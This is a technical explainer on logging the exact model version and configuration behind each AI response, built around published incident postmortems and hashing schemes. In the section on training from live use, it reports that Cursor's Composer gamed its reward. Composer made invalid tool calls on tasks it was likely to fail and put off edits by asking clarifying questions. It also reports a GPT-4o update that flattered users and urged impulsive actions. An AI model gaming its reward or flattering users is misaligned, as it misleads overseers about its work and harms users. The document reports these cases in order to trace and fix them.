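# Recording which model version produced each AI output, so that incidents can be traced

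## Why one model name can stand for many versions

A version record is a stored entry that links one response from an AI system to everything that produced it. Operators keep these records so they can trace a harmful or faulty answer to the version of the system that gave it. The model's name is seldom enough to identify the version, because companies that run AI models change the system without changing its name, and they often run several versions under one name at the same time.

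Suppose a user writes to the operator of a chat assistant on a Friday to report that last Tuesday the assistant told her to take a dangerous combination of two medicines. She attaches a screenshot showing the answer, the name of the product and perhaps the name of a model. The operator must work out from this what produced the answer, and whether other users are still getting answers like it.

### How a response comes about

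A language model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training has set. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Given a text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Separate code called the sampler picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Operators can adjust the temperature, which controls how far the choice can stray from the most likely token, and use top-p sampling, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, typically sets this threshold at 0.99 or 0.999, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Because each token is picked at random, an operator who re-enters the user's question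 on Friday may get a harmless answer even if nothing has changed since Tuesday.

The user's question is only part of the text the model receives. The operator puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before it. The model may also call tools, such as a web search or a program that reads files, whose results are added to the text. The harness, the product code around the model, assembles all of this, runs the tool calls and fills in any settings the user has not chosen. The configuration is everything that shapes a response: weights, serving software, prompts, sampling settings, tools and harness.

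The harness can change a good deal while the weights stay the same. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On March 26, it shipped an update that was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug caused the update to keep clearing that reasoning on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt that capped most final answers at 100 words. It undid or fixed the changes on April 7, 10 and 20, respectively. Counting only these changes, Claude Opus 4.6 ran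 in five different setups within seven weeks for Claude Code users on default settings. None of the changes affected software that called the same model directly through Anthropic's API, the interface for outside developers.

The version can also vary by server. A popular model runs on many machines at once, which may differ from one another, and a router sends each request to one of them. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells access through its own API and the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Each combination of software, numerical precision and hardware is a separate serving build. Anthropic aims for equal quality across these builds but did not achieve it in August 2025.

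From August 5 of that year, the router sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had set up for a coming feature that would allow much longer inputs. Those servers gave worse answers. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Routing was "sticky", meaning that a user sent to the wrong server would probably be sent there again with the next request. Some people therefore got worse answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

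A second fault from the same weeks was harder to trace to a particular server. On TPUs, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together). Anthropic found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An operator investigating a past answer would need to know which build of the serving software handled it, and the model name doesn't identify the build.

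### Aliases, snapshots and staged releases

A model name is either a snapshot, which is fixed to one released model, or an alias, whose target can change so that customers get new releases without editing their software. For example, Google changes the model behind its alias gemini-flash-latest at each release, after two weeks' notice by email. Its "stable" names point to specific models, which Google says "usually don't change".

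A name's format doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes this as a common source of confusion. OpenAI uses the terms more loosely. Its *Changelog* (2026) calls chat-latest a "snapshot", although the company introduced the name on May 28 and changed the model behind it on June 24, August 6 and October 7. The name's meaning also changed, from the latest of ChatGPT's "Instant" models in June to the latest model available to paying subscribers on two plans by August.

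In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a customer asked when the alias gpt-4o had started to point to the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A reply listed the current snapshot for each alias, but someone investigating an old answer needs to know which snapshot the alias pointed to on the day of that answer.

Even when a model name refers to a fixed snapshot, other parts of the system can change. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID will not change, but it reserves the right to change the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen inputs and outputs) and the sampling code. It says such a change is the most likely explanation when a stable model starts to behave differently. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models'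 image understanding. It kept both names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

Releases also overlap in time. Many operators first send a small share of traffic to a new version (a canary release) and widen the release if nothing goes wrong. In an A/B test, they give two versions to two groups of users at once and compare the results. If a version turns out badly, they roll back to the earlier one, which can also take days to reach every server. During these periods, two versions run under one name, so the date of a response does not show which version produced it.

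In spring 2025, the name "GPT-4o" covered more than one version of the model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update on April 25 that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, and started rolling it back on April 28. Some testers had sensed that the model was slightly off, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but OpenAI launched it because it did well with users in A/B tests. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title as OpenAI's article, noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. A transcript from that spring labelled "GPT-4o" could come from the flattering version or the one before or after it, and the date would not show which around April 25 and April 28, when the rollout and rollback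 were under way.

### Models that train on live use

Five major updates under one name is a small number compared with what Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, has released. Cursor has retrained models on its customers' reactions and released the new versions several times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025).

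The method is reinforcement learning (RL). A training program gives each of the model's actions a score, the reward, and adjusts the weights so that actions with high rewards become likelier. In Jain's simplified example an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

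so the model scores best if it shows only suggestions with more than a one-in-four chance of acceptance.

Frequent releases follow from the mathematics. The direction in which to adjust the weights θ is

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)],

where s is the state of the programmer's code, a the model's action, R the reward, and π(a | s, θ) the probability that the model with weights θ takes that action. The average, E, runs over actions that this same model takes. After one update, the data in hand describe the previous model's actions, and Cursor has to put the new checkpoint in front of users to get fresh data. In September 2025 one round of releasing a checkpoint and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Around the clock, that would come to between 12 and 16 checkpoints a day, each answering some 25 to 33 million requests. Most other providers, Jain observed, bring out a new model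 every few months and give it a name.

By March 2026 Cursor was applying the approach to Composer, a larger model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new checkpoint for serious regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. It shipped these checkpoints "behind Auto", the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user, so the people who received them had not picked a model name. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and the model's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often.

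These release rates apply only to the dates given. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the company's most capable model is now Grok 4.7, which it trained with SpaceXAI. In July 2026, Cursor still offered Composer 2.5 and planned more models of that size, according to *Introducing Grok 4.5*.

Training of this kind can also introduce faults that nobody chose to release. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer gained reward without doing better work. In the first, the training program discarded any example where the model made an invalid tool call. Composer began making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures. In the second, part of the reward depended on the code the model wrote. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking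 the user clarifying questions, because code it did not write could not lower its score. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

A habit like that doesn't appear in release notes, so an investigator has to use the data to find when it began. For the broken tool calls, the investigator would calculate the share of invalid calls for each checkpoint and look for the first checkpoint where that share rises. Counts by calendar day would combine four or five checkpoints. Clock times work somewhat better, but they fail during a rollout and in sessions that outlast a checkpoint. The clarifying questions are even harder to trace, because a single one is normal and often welcome, and only a falling rate of edits reveals the habit. That rate also depends on the users, who may bring different work on a Monday than on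 a Sunday. To separate a change in the model from a change in its users, the investigator needs to know which checkpoint produced each response. The same information shows which users received responses from the affected checkpoints.

### Which version, and whether it was at fault

The operator with the complaint about last Tuesday has two questions to answer, and answering one does not answer the other. The first, identification, is which configuration produced that response. The second, causal attribution, is whether something in that configuration caused the failure or made it more frequent.

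Anthropic added a word limit to Claude Code's system prompt on April 16, 2026, the day it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. A programmer who got poor code from Opus 4.7 on April 17 could have identified the exact configuration and still not known whether the cause was the new weights, the new instruction or chance in sampling. To find out, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the word limit on both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, which points to the instruction rather than the new weights. But that drop is an average, so it doesn't show whether the programmer's own code would have been better without the limit.

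Sometimes the cause of a fault remains uncertain even when the software version is known. In 2025 Anthropic confirmed the fault in token selection on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Sonnet 4. It knew what software Sonnet 4 was running but, after a long investigation, could not reproduce the fault there. It rolled the change back anyway. In the misrouting of August 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had no clear way to connect rising complaints with the recent changes its engineers knew about, partly because its privacy rules limited their access to users' conversations. Recording the server pool beside each complaint would probably have exposed the pattern sooner.

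How fully each question must be answered depends on who is asking. Engineers want to know which change to undo, and they can act on a suspicion, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4. Customers who build products on a model want to know whether it changed and which of their own results to recheck. A regulator is likely to ask how many people a faulty version reached and whether it is still running. A court hearing a claim over the advice about the two medicines is concerned with a single answer. Proof that one version gave dangerous advice more often than its predecessor would help the user little if nobody could show that her answer came from that version.

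## What the record must contain

The operator who received the complaint about the two medicines can identify the version that produced the answer only if the company stored that version's details at the time. A component belongs in the version record if changing it can change a response and somebody can change it without renaming the product.

Many components pass this test. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a protocol for testing AI systems that businesses buy, defines a system by eight parts: the model, the serving route (the company and servers that run it), the numerical precision, the reasoning effort, the limits on the size of inputs and outputs, the tools, the required output format and the test harness. *STONIC* (2026), a study of the values that models express, also counts corrections to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Both lists come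 from controlled tests, but a live product also has safety filters, stored memories about its users and experiments in progress.

### From the weights to the server

The record must contain a weights digest for the source checkpoint, as it came out of training, and another for the weight files that the servers loaded. A weights digest is a short hash computed from the files, and it changes if any byte changes. A fault from training, such as Composer's broken tool calls, appears in every copy of the source checkpoint. A fault in only one copy suggests that something went wrong when engineers converted the files, or somebody deployed the wrong ones.

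Digests would also show that a provider had put a different model behind an old name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Google has redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash since October 8, 2026. Google announced this in its changelog, but the API responses don't show it. Customers can't compute the digest of a model they reach through an API, so they depend on what the provider returns with each response.

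Many operators customize one base model for several customers with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that the server applies on top of the base weights. If one customer gets wrong answers while others on the same base model do not, the server may have loaded another customer's adapter, or one made for an earlier base model. The base files are the same in both cases, so the record must also include a digest of the adapter.

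Precision is the number of bits the server uses for each weight. Operators often quantise a model, rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory. Earlier research cited by Stenstrom and colleagues found that quantising mainly harms multi-step arithmetic and exact numbers, so a quantised copy might converse well but miscalculate a dose.

Even at the same precision, the same weights can perform very differently on different servers. Stenstrom and colleagues gave 128 business tasks to the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B through three hosting companies, all at 8-bit precision. It scored 26.12, 62.25 and 68.27 out of 100. The first host rejected requests with more than four images, although the tests included up to thirteen. The second cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, although it advertised a maximum of 262,144. Neither limit can be identified from the model's name. The tasks ran only once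 on each host, so chance may explain part of the gap.

Smaller details of the serving build can matter too. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), a study of how models revise their answers, compared running a Llama model on four requests at a time with running it on one. The results differed in seven of eight test cases, even though the model always picked the most likely token. Batching was faster, but the study dropped it. An operator can rarely log which requests shared a batch, but can record the batching settings as part of the serving build.

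Without such a record, a change in the results of Facchini's own experiment remains unexplained. In September 2025 and again a year later, the same snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, decided how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. It favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the extra money it gave them the second time was about four fifths of the original amount. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can change a model's output. Facchini found no document linking such a change to this result.

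The router's decision helps explain faults that affect only some users, as in August 2025. The record should name the server pool the router chose and, if the router also chooses between models, the model. One entry in Stenstrom and colleagues' tests sent text to GLM-5.2 and images to GLM-5V-Turbo. If a product built this way misreads an invoice, the investigator needs to know which model read it.

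The record must include the safety filter's version and whether the filter passed, altered or blocked the response. Safety filters can cause a sudden rise in refusals, or let through an answer that they used to block. On July 1, 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, so the weights digest would have been the same before and after.

### The text the model received

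A single line of the system prompt can change behaviour substantially. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt a published simulation in which 24 copies of a model repeatedly choose between two letters and score points when they match their partners. With the original instructions, which ask the model to forecast a player's choice as an outside observer, 7 of 20 runs settled on the letter M. When the researchers addressed the model as a player, all 20 runs settled on M, and they did so three times faster.

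The layout of a prompt matters as well as its content. Downes and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues, who gave models the same description of a character as prose, as a bullet list and as a table. Changing the format moved the rate at which the characters cooperated by as much as 76 percentage points on one model and by about one point on another, DeepSeek-V3. An operator should therefore store the template that assembles the prompt along with the words that go into it.

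Tools add two components to record, the tool definitions and the tool server. The definitions describe what each tool does and how to call it, and a badly worded one can make the model pick the wrong tool. The server runs the call, and its owner can update it without changing the definitions. Suppose the medical assistant looked up the two medicines in an interaction database after an update had dropped the relevant entry. The result would have been wrong even though the model called the tool correctly. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a test of financial agents, records the tool's name, the arguments, the returned value and a hash of that value for each call. Adding the tool server's version would show whether an update came before the bad result.

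The retrieval index is the collection of documents that the harness searches for passages to give the model. If the index contains an outdated leaflet, the model can quote it accurately and still give wrong advice. The record should hold the version of the index and the identifiers of the passages retrieved. These show which passages the model received, but not which it relied on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to trace what AI agents do, also distinguishes influence from support, because a tool's result can influence a decision without justifying it.

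Some products keep notes about a user between sessions, called memory, which can produce faults that only that user sees. If the assistant had wrongly noted that the user was already taking one of the medicines safely, an engineer with a fresh account could not reproduce the answer. The operator needs the version of the user's memory from when the answer was produced and the rule that selected notes from it. Downes and colleagues point out that a rule such as "top-ranked memories" is incomplete unless it states how many memories to select.

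### Settings, experiments and the harness

Sampling settings explain some obvious faults in outputs. A high temperature can make answers erratic, a low limit on output length can cut off a warning at the end, and low reasoning effort can cause careless mistakes on hard questions. The record should include the values the server used, including defaults, because defaults can change. When a provider does not reveal a value, Stenstrom and colleagues write "def." in their table of settings instead of guessing.

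The record needs the user's experiment arms, which are the versions of each running A/B test that the user received, because different arms can make the same model and client program behave differently for two people. It also needs the harness version, because the harness may discard a reply it cannot parse and ask the model again, and the user then sees only the second attempt. If part of the harness runs on the user's computer, the record needs both the client's version and the server's.

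### Computing a weights digest

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes. If one byte of the file changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A program can read the file in small blocks as it computes the hash, so even a very large file needs little memory. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026), a program that supervises models running on a local machine, uses blocks of one mebibyte and starts the model only if the file's size and hash match the expected values.

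Large models usually come in shards, separate files that each hold part of the weights. The operator hashes each file, writes the paths and hashes into a list called a manifest, and hashes the manifest:

dᵢ = SHA-256(fileᵢ)

W = SHA-256(path₁, d₁; path₂, d₂; …; pathₙ, dₙ)

The paths must be in a fixed order, or the same files would give different digests. Sigstore's *model_signing*, a library for signing models, builds manifests from whole files or pieces of files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that can also cover configuration files and tokenizers, which affect responses too.

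A digest identifies bytes, and the same model can be stored as different bytes. Suppose an operator moves a model from eight chips to sixteen and splits its weights into sixteen files instead of eight. Every weight keeps its value, but each file now holds a different part of the model, so every dᵢ changes and so does W. Removing metadata also changes the digests. *PDE-OBS* (2026), a benchmark for models of physical systems, stripped leftover training data such as optimizer settings from its checkpoints before release and published a list matching each original digest to the new one. An operator needs the same kind of list, because an investigator with only the served digest could not tell that the files came from the checkpoint the safety team had tested.

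Quantisation changes a model's weights, and one source checkpoint can yield many different quantised files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded model repositories in GGUF, a file format popular for running models locally. None recorded the full build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings used to produce the quantised file.

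Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate the files of four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tried. After supplying two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight target files on one type of processor. The missing details were the recipe that sets the precision of each part of the model and a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds. They conclude that a hash of the source weights, even a signed one, cannot show which quantised file a user should accept. The operator should log hashes of both the source weights and the quantised file, together with the recipe, the calibration file (statistics that guide the rounding) and the build environment used to produce one from the other.

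Hashing every release in full takes time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes reusing the hashes of parts that have not changed, which helps when an update changes only a few layers. This would save little time for a company that adjusts all of a model's weights several times a day.

A correct digest can still describe the wrong file if somebody replaces the file after the check and before the server loads it. Fisa acknowledges this gap in Caleta. The system in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) closes it by reading the file into memory once, checking those bytes and building the model from the same bytes. Checking the server's list of models can also fail to show which weights served a particular request. In DFAH-Bench, that list matched the expected digests before and after each turn, but the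 requests used names whose target could change, so the check could not establish which weights had served any one request. The safest source for the digest is therefore the process that loaded the weights and produced the response.

### Configuration identifiers and the release register

Millions of responses share the same list of components, so the operator can save space by hashing the list once and storing only the resulting configuration identifier with each response.

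The list must first have a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it. The settings {"temperature": 1.0, "top_p": 0.99} and {"top_p": 0.99, "temperature": 1} mean the same thing, but their bytes differ and so would their hashes. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, set out a standard way to write data in the JSON format, which fixes the order of the names, the spacing and the form of the numbers. The identifier is then

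C = SHA-256(canonical list of components).

Stenstrom and colleagues compute identifiers for their test runs this way. If anything in the plan for a run differs, even a detail the tester thinks unimportant, the hash changes and the tester must start a new run. Testers are therefore not tempted to decide afterwards that a difference did not matter.

Components that many requests share belong in the hashed list: the weights digests, serving build, system prompt, tool definitions, filter versions and default settings. Details that vary between requests, such as the seed or the passages retrieved, belong in the record of the individual response, because hashing them would create a new identifier for almost every response. Settings that customers can choose freely belong there too. Experiment arms are also best kept there, because ten independent tests with two arms each would split every release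 into 1,024 configurations.

The full list can't be recovered from its hash, so the operator keeps a release register, a table that records the list for each configuration identifier and when and where that configuration was live. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), a study of groups of cooperating models, illustrates the need. Its researchers had stored prompt hashes, configuration fingerprints and seeds. They recovered the prompt templates, rebuilt the audited prompts and obtained the same hashes. But they had not archived the exact source code for every run, so they could not fully specify all the runs from a single version of the code. A register should keep the prompt texts, code versions and software images themselves, or a reliable pointer to each.

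The record should also mark missing values explicitly, because an investigator who mistakes a blank for a default value could pursue the wrong cause. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* reports that its launch records lacked driver versions and full weight hashes, and it marks those fields as missing.

With a register, an investigator can compare two configurations component by component. Stenstrom and colleagues did this for two runs of the model Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 77.38 and 82.54 at the same precision and reasoning effort. The serving route, the harness generation and the program that reads the model's tool calls all differed, so they could not attribute the improvement to the route alone.

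*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) suggests filling a register by having the deployment software log each change to the serving configuration or to the share of users who receive it. People who approve releases record their decisions in the same log. An investigator can then reconstruct what was live on a given day and who authorised it. During a canary release, when two versions are live, the configuration identifier stored with a response shows which version produced it.

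### One row for each response

With the shared components in the register, the entry for a single response can be small:

| Field | Bytes | Use |
|---|---:|---|
| Response ID | 16 | Finds the entry from a complaint |
| Time | 8 | Places the response in the order of events |
| Configuration identifier | 32 | Leads to the full list in the register |
| Keyed hash of the input | 32 | Checks a reconstructed input |
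| Hash of the output | 32 | Checks a copy of the answer |
| Seed | 8 | Repeats the sampler's random choices |
| Server | 8 | Reveals faults confined to some machines |
| Experiment arms | 16 | Shows which test versions applied |
| Parent response | 16 | Links to the previous response in the session |
| **Total** | **168** | |

A million such rows take up 168 megabytes, excluding indexes. The 16 bytes for experiment arms can record assignments for up to 128 two-arm tests.

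The input is everything the model received, including the system prompt, earlier messages and tool results. A keyed hash mixes in a secret key that only the operator holds, which prevents anyone else who obtains the table from hashing likely questions and looking for matches. If a user has lost the response ID but can supply the exact text of the output, the operator can find the row by its output hash. A single different character prevents a match, so text retyped from a screenshot may well fail.

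Some products need a larger row. An assistant that uses retrieval and memory needs at least a hash of the list of passages and another of the memory notes, which brings the row to 232 bytes. The operator must also keep old versions of the index and the notes, because the hashes are only useful for checking a reconstruction made from them.

### Five configurations of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's postmortem of April 23, 2026, on the complaints about Claude Code, shows what these fields would have revealed. The weights and the API did not change, so the model's name and weights digest could not have distinguished good sessions from bad ones. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the lost reasoning.

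Its three changes overlapped. Since each was either on or off, they could have produced eight combinations. For users of Opus 4.6 who kept the default settings, the dates give five:

| Configuration | Default effort | Older reasoning after an idle hour | Length limits in the prompt | Live in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Kept | No | Until March 4; April 10–16; from April 20 |
| B | Medium | Kept | No | March 4–26 |
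| C | Medium | Dropped every turn | No | March 26–April 7 |
| D | High | Dropped every turn | No | April 7–10 |
| E | High | Kept | Yes | April 16–20 |

A user who complained on March 20 and again on April 8 would have been reporting two different problems, low effort in B and dropped reasoning in D. Investigators comparing D with A in a register would have had only one of the three changes to investigate, the dropped reasoning.

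The table assumes that the April 10 fix restored the original behaviour. If the repaired client still cleared old reasoning once, as Anthropic had intended, the periods after April 10 differ from the period before March 4, and the count rises to six. A configuration identifier computed from the code and settings would show whether these periods differ.

The dates are also only approximate for any one person, because the fix came with version 2.1.101 of the client program and people who had not updated still had the bug after April 10. The version number had reached 2.1.116 by April 20. If the hashed list includes the harness version, each of those releases gets a new identifier even when nothing relevant has changed. An investigator therefore needs to be able to group configurations by a single component, such as all those with medium effort, as well as look them up individually.

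Not everyone in configurations C and D experienced the bug either, because it started only after an idle hour and lasted until the user restarted the program. The sample row has no field for idle time, but the investigator can find any gap of more than an hour by following the parent links back through a session and comparing the times. A better record would also include the option the client sent with each request to tell the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning.

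Users could also choose their own effort level, so the record needs the value sent with the request as well as the default. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One internally tested how the server queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning. That change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Recording each session's experiment arms would have let them compare affected sessions with their own.

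### Full capture or a minimal record

An operator could go further and store every input, tool result and answer in full. An investigator could then read what the model had received and run the request again. But the operator would also hold many private conversations, including medical questions like the one about the two medicines.

By contrast, each time Caleta runs a model, it can record hashes of the model file and the serving program, along with the launch settings, but it leaves out prompts and responses. Fisa notes that a matching hash does not identify who published the file, and that the record cannot prove to an outsider what ran, because it is unsigned and comes from the same program it describes.

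Ojewale and colleagues propose a compromise in which the general log holds hashes and redacted summaries and points to fuller logs that fewer people can open. They argue that an operator needs enough detail to tell when a configuration change plausibly explains a change in results, but that the log should not keep "every low-level knob".

It is hard to know in advance which details those will be. Downes and colleagues' results give some support for leaving things out. Besides changing the observer to a player, they varied five features of their simulation, such as the format of the memory and the way players are paired. The share of runs that settled on M stayed between 30% and 55%, with no clear difference from the original 35%. But with only 20 runs for each version, they could have missed a moderate effect. And before Anthropic's fault of August 2025 or Liu and Tsai's experiment, few engineers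 would have listed batch size or a compiler's rounding setting as a likely cause of a bad answer.

The register makes much of this choice unnecessary. Adding a hundred settings to the hashed list does not make a row any larger, and the operator stores the list only once per configuration. It makes sense to record shared components in full and be selective about details specific to a single response, because those details take up most of the storage and create the privacy risks.

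Inferring a missing component later is a poor substitute for recording it. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of ten configurations had produced a run, using behaviour such as how often the agent searched. The classifier was right for 66% of 861 runs, compared with 12% for always guessing the most common configuration. At that accuracy, it would assign about a third of incidents to the wrong configuration, and a single chat answer offers far fewer clues than a long agent run. Adding a field later also leaves it empty in earlier records. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) began recording exact model versions after its first tests, and 72 of its 250 attempts with gpt-4o have no exact version recorded.

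Operators have no common standard for which fields to keep. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models. They rate ordinary logging as mature but describe provenance for individual outputs as "emerging, with no standardised schema", and found no templates for it in the literature. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 71 works on tracing agents, list a unified format among the open problems. Published research also leaves out details. Downes and colleagues examined 28 published simulations that use language models and found that in 77% of cases a reader would have to guess how the prompts were built or the answers parsed. None of the papers fully specified its main call to the model.

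A model developer and a cloud company that resells the model may hash different lists of components, and their identifiers will then differ even for the same configuration. This makes an incident that involves both companies harder to trace. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a small core of fields that everyone shares, with additions for each industry. Until such a core exists, companies that serve the same model can exchange their component lists and hash the version of the list's format along with its contents.

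## Capturing the version when the response is generated

A version record is useful only if its values describe the response the user received, but no single program has all of those values. The woman's question about the two medicines passed through a client, a gateway, a router and an inference server before she got an answer, and each had different values.

### The path of one request

The client is the app or web page on the user's device. It can record its own version, the text the user typed, the answer as displayed and any experiment arms it assigned locally. It has no copy of the system prompt, and the model name it displays is often just a product label.

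The gateway is the operator's entry point. It checks the user's account and, in many products, runs the server side of the harness, so it can record the full text that goes to the model. If it also resolves aliases, it can record which snapshot an alias points to at that moment. It has no information about which machine will answer.

The router chooses the machine that generates each response. It can record its choice and the name of the server pool, which would expose a fault like Anthropic's misrouting of August 2025. But the pool's name only describes what engineers meant to install there.

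The inference server loads the weights and produces the tokens, so it has access to the weight files, the adapter, the numerical precision, the version of the serving software, the seed and the sampling settings that actually applied. It usually has no information about the user or the experiment arms she is assigned to. The system prompt, the retrieved passages and her question reach it as one sequence of tokens, with no version numbers attached.

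A safety filter may alter the answer on its way back, or the harness may discard it and ask the model again, so the best place to write the record is the gateway, once the filter has finished. The gateway creates the response ID when the request arrives and passes it on. The router and the inference server return their own values in headers with the answer, and the gateway combines these with its own components and computes the configuration identifier. If the connection fails midway, the headers never arrive, so the inference server should also log the response ID and the weights digest in a short entry.

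### Why the inference server should report its weights

When a server loads a model's weights, it can compute a 32-byte digest from the copy in memory and attach it to every response. If the operator swaps weights without restarting the server, the server has to update the digest in the same step. Looking up the version in the operator's deployment plan takes less work, but the plan lists only what each server should be running. It is wrong whenever a server fails to restart, loads an old copy of the weights from its disk or is offline when an update goes out. A version label copied from the server's launch settings can be wrong in the same cases, because it only repeats the plan.

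Timestamps have a different weakness, since two versions can be running at the same time during an upgrade. Suppose an operator runs a model on six servers and begins replacing version A with version B at 14:00. Engineers take out one server at a time, and each returns with version B after five minutes. A user complains about an answer produced at 14:12. At that moment servers 1 and 2 are running B, server 3 is out of service, and servers 4, 5 and 6 are running A. If the router spreads requests evenly, there is a 40% chance that B produced the answer and a 60% chance that A did.

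Recording the server's number as well would be enough to identify the version only if every step went to plan. Suppose the download to server 5 fails, and the server returns at 14:25 still running A. The plan shows the release as complete at 14:30. From then on, about one response in six comes from A, but anyone relying on the plan would attribute them all to B. A digest from server 5 would reveal the error in the server's first response.

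In the original example, both versions are live for 20 minutes, from 14:05 to 14:25. That matters little for a model that changes twice a year. But if the model changed as often as Cursor's Tab model, which gets a new checkpoint every 1.5 to 2 hours, an output could have come from either of two versions during 17% to 22% of the day.

The operator also has to decide which time to record. On November 17, 2026, OpenAI began offering cheaper background processing with a completion window of two or eight hours, so a response can arrive hours after the request. The response object in OpenAI's API reference page *Cancel a response* has separate timestamps for creation and completion, and a new model version could be released between the two.

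The deployment plan is still worth keeping, because a mismatch between the plan and the reported digests points to a failed release. A reported digest is weaker evidence for outsiders because the operator controls the software that computes it, so customers who doubt the digest have to test the API themselves.

### Requested and served values

Logs often record which model the caller requested but not which model responded. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report on their own operation, has a separate field for each. Both fields are attributes of a span, which is OpenTelemetry's record of a single operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines gen_ai.request.model as the name of the model requested and gen_ai.response.model as the name of the model that provided the response, with gpt-4 and gpt-4-0613 as their respective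 example values. Software must record the requested model's name if it is available, but recording the responding model's name is only "recommended".

The distinction between requested and actual values also applies to other settings. OpenAI sells several service tiers with different speeds and prices, and the tier that handles a request can differ from the one the customer chose. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* has one field for the requested tier and another for the tier used. Temperature and top-p have only a request field, so if a customer relies on the default temperature, the span doesn't record it. Spans for GPT-6 Astra also lack both settings because the model doesn't accept custom values for them. The span includes a seed only if the request did.

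Even the recorded provider name can be wrong, because many companies offer models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's. Logging software on the client side may record OpenAI as the provider when another company's model answered. OpenTelemetry suggests using the two model names and the server's address to help identify the actual provider. If the request goes through a proxy, the client should record the address of the server behind it, when available.

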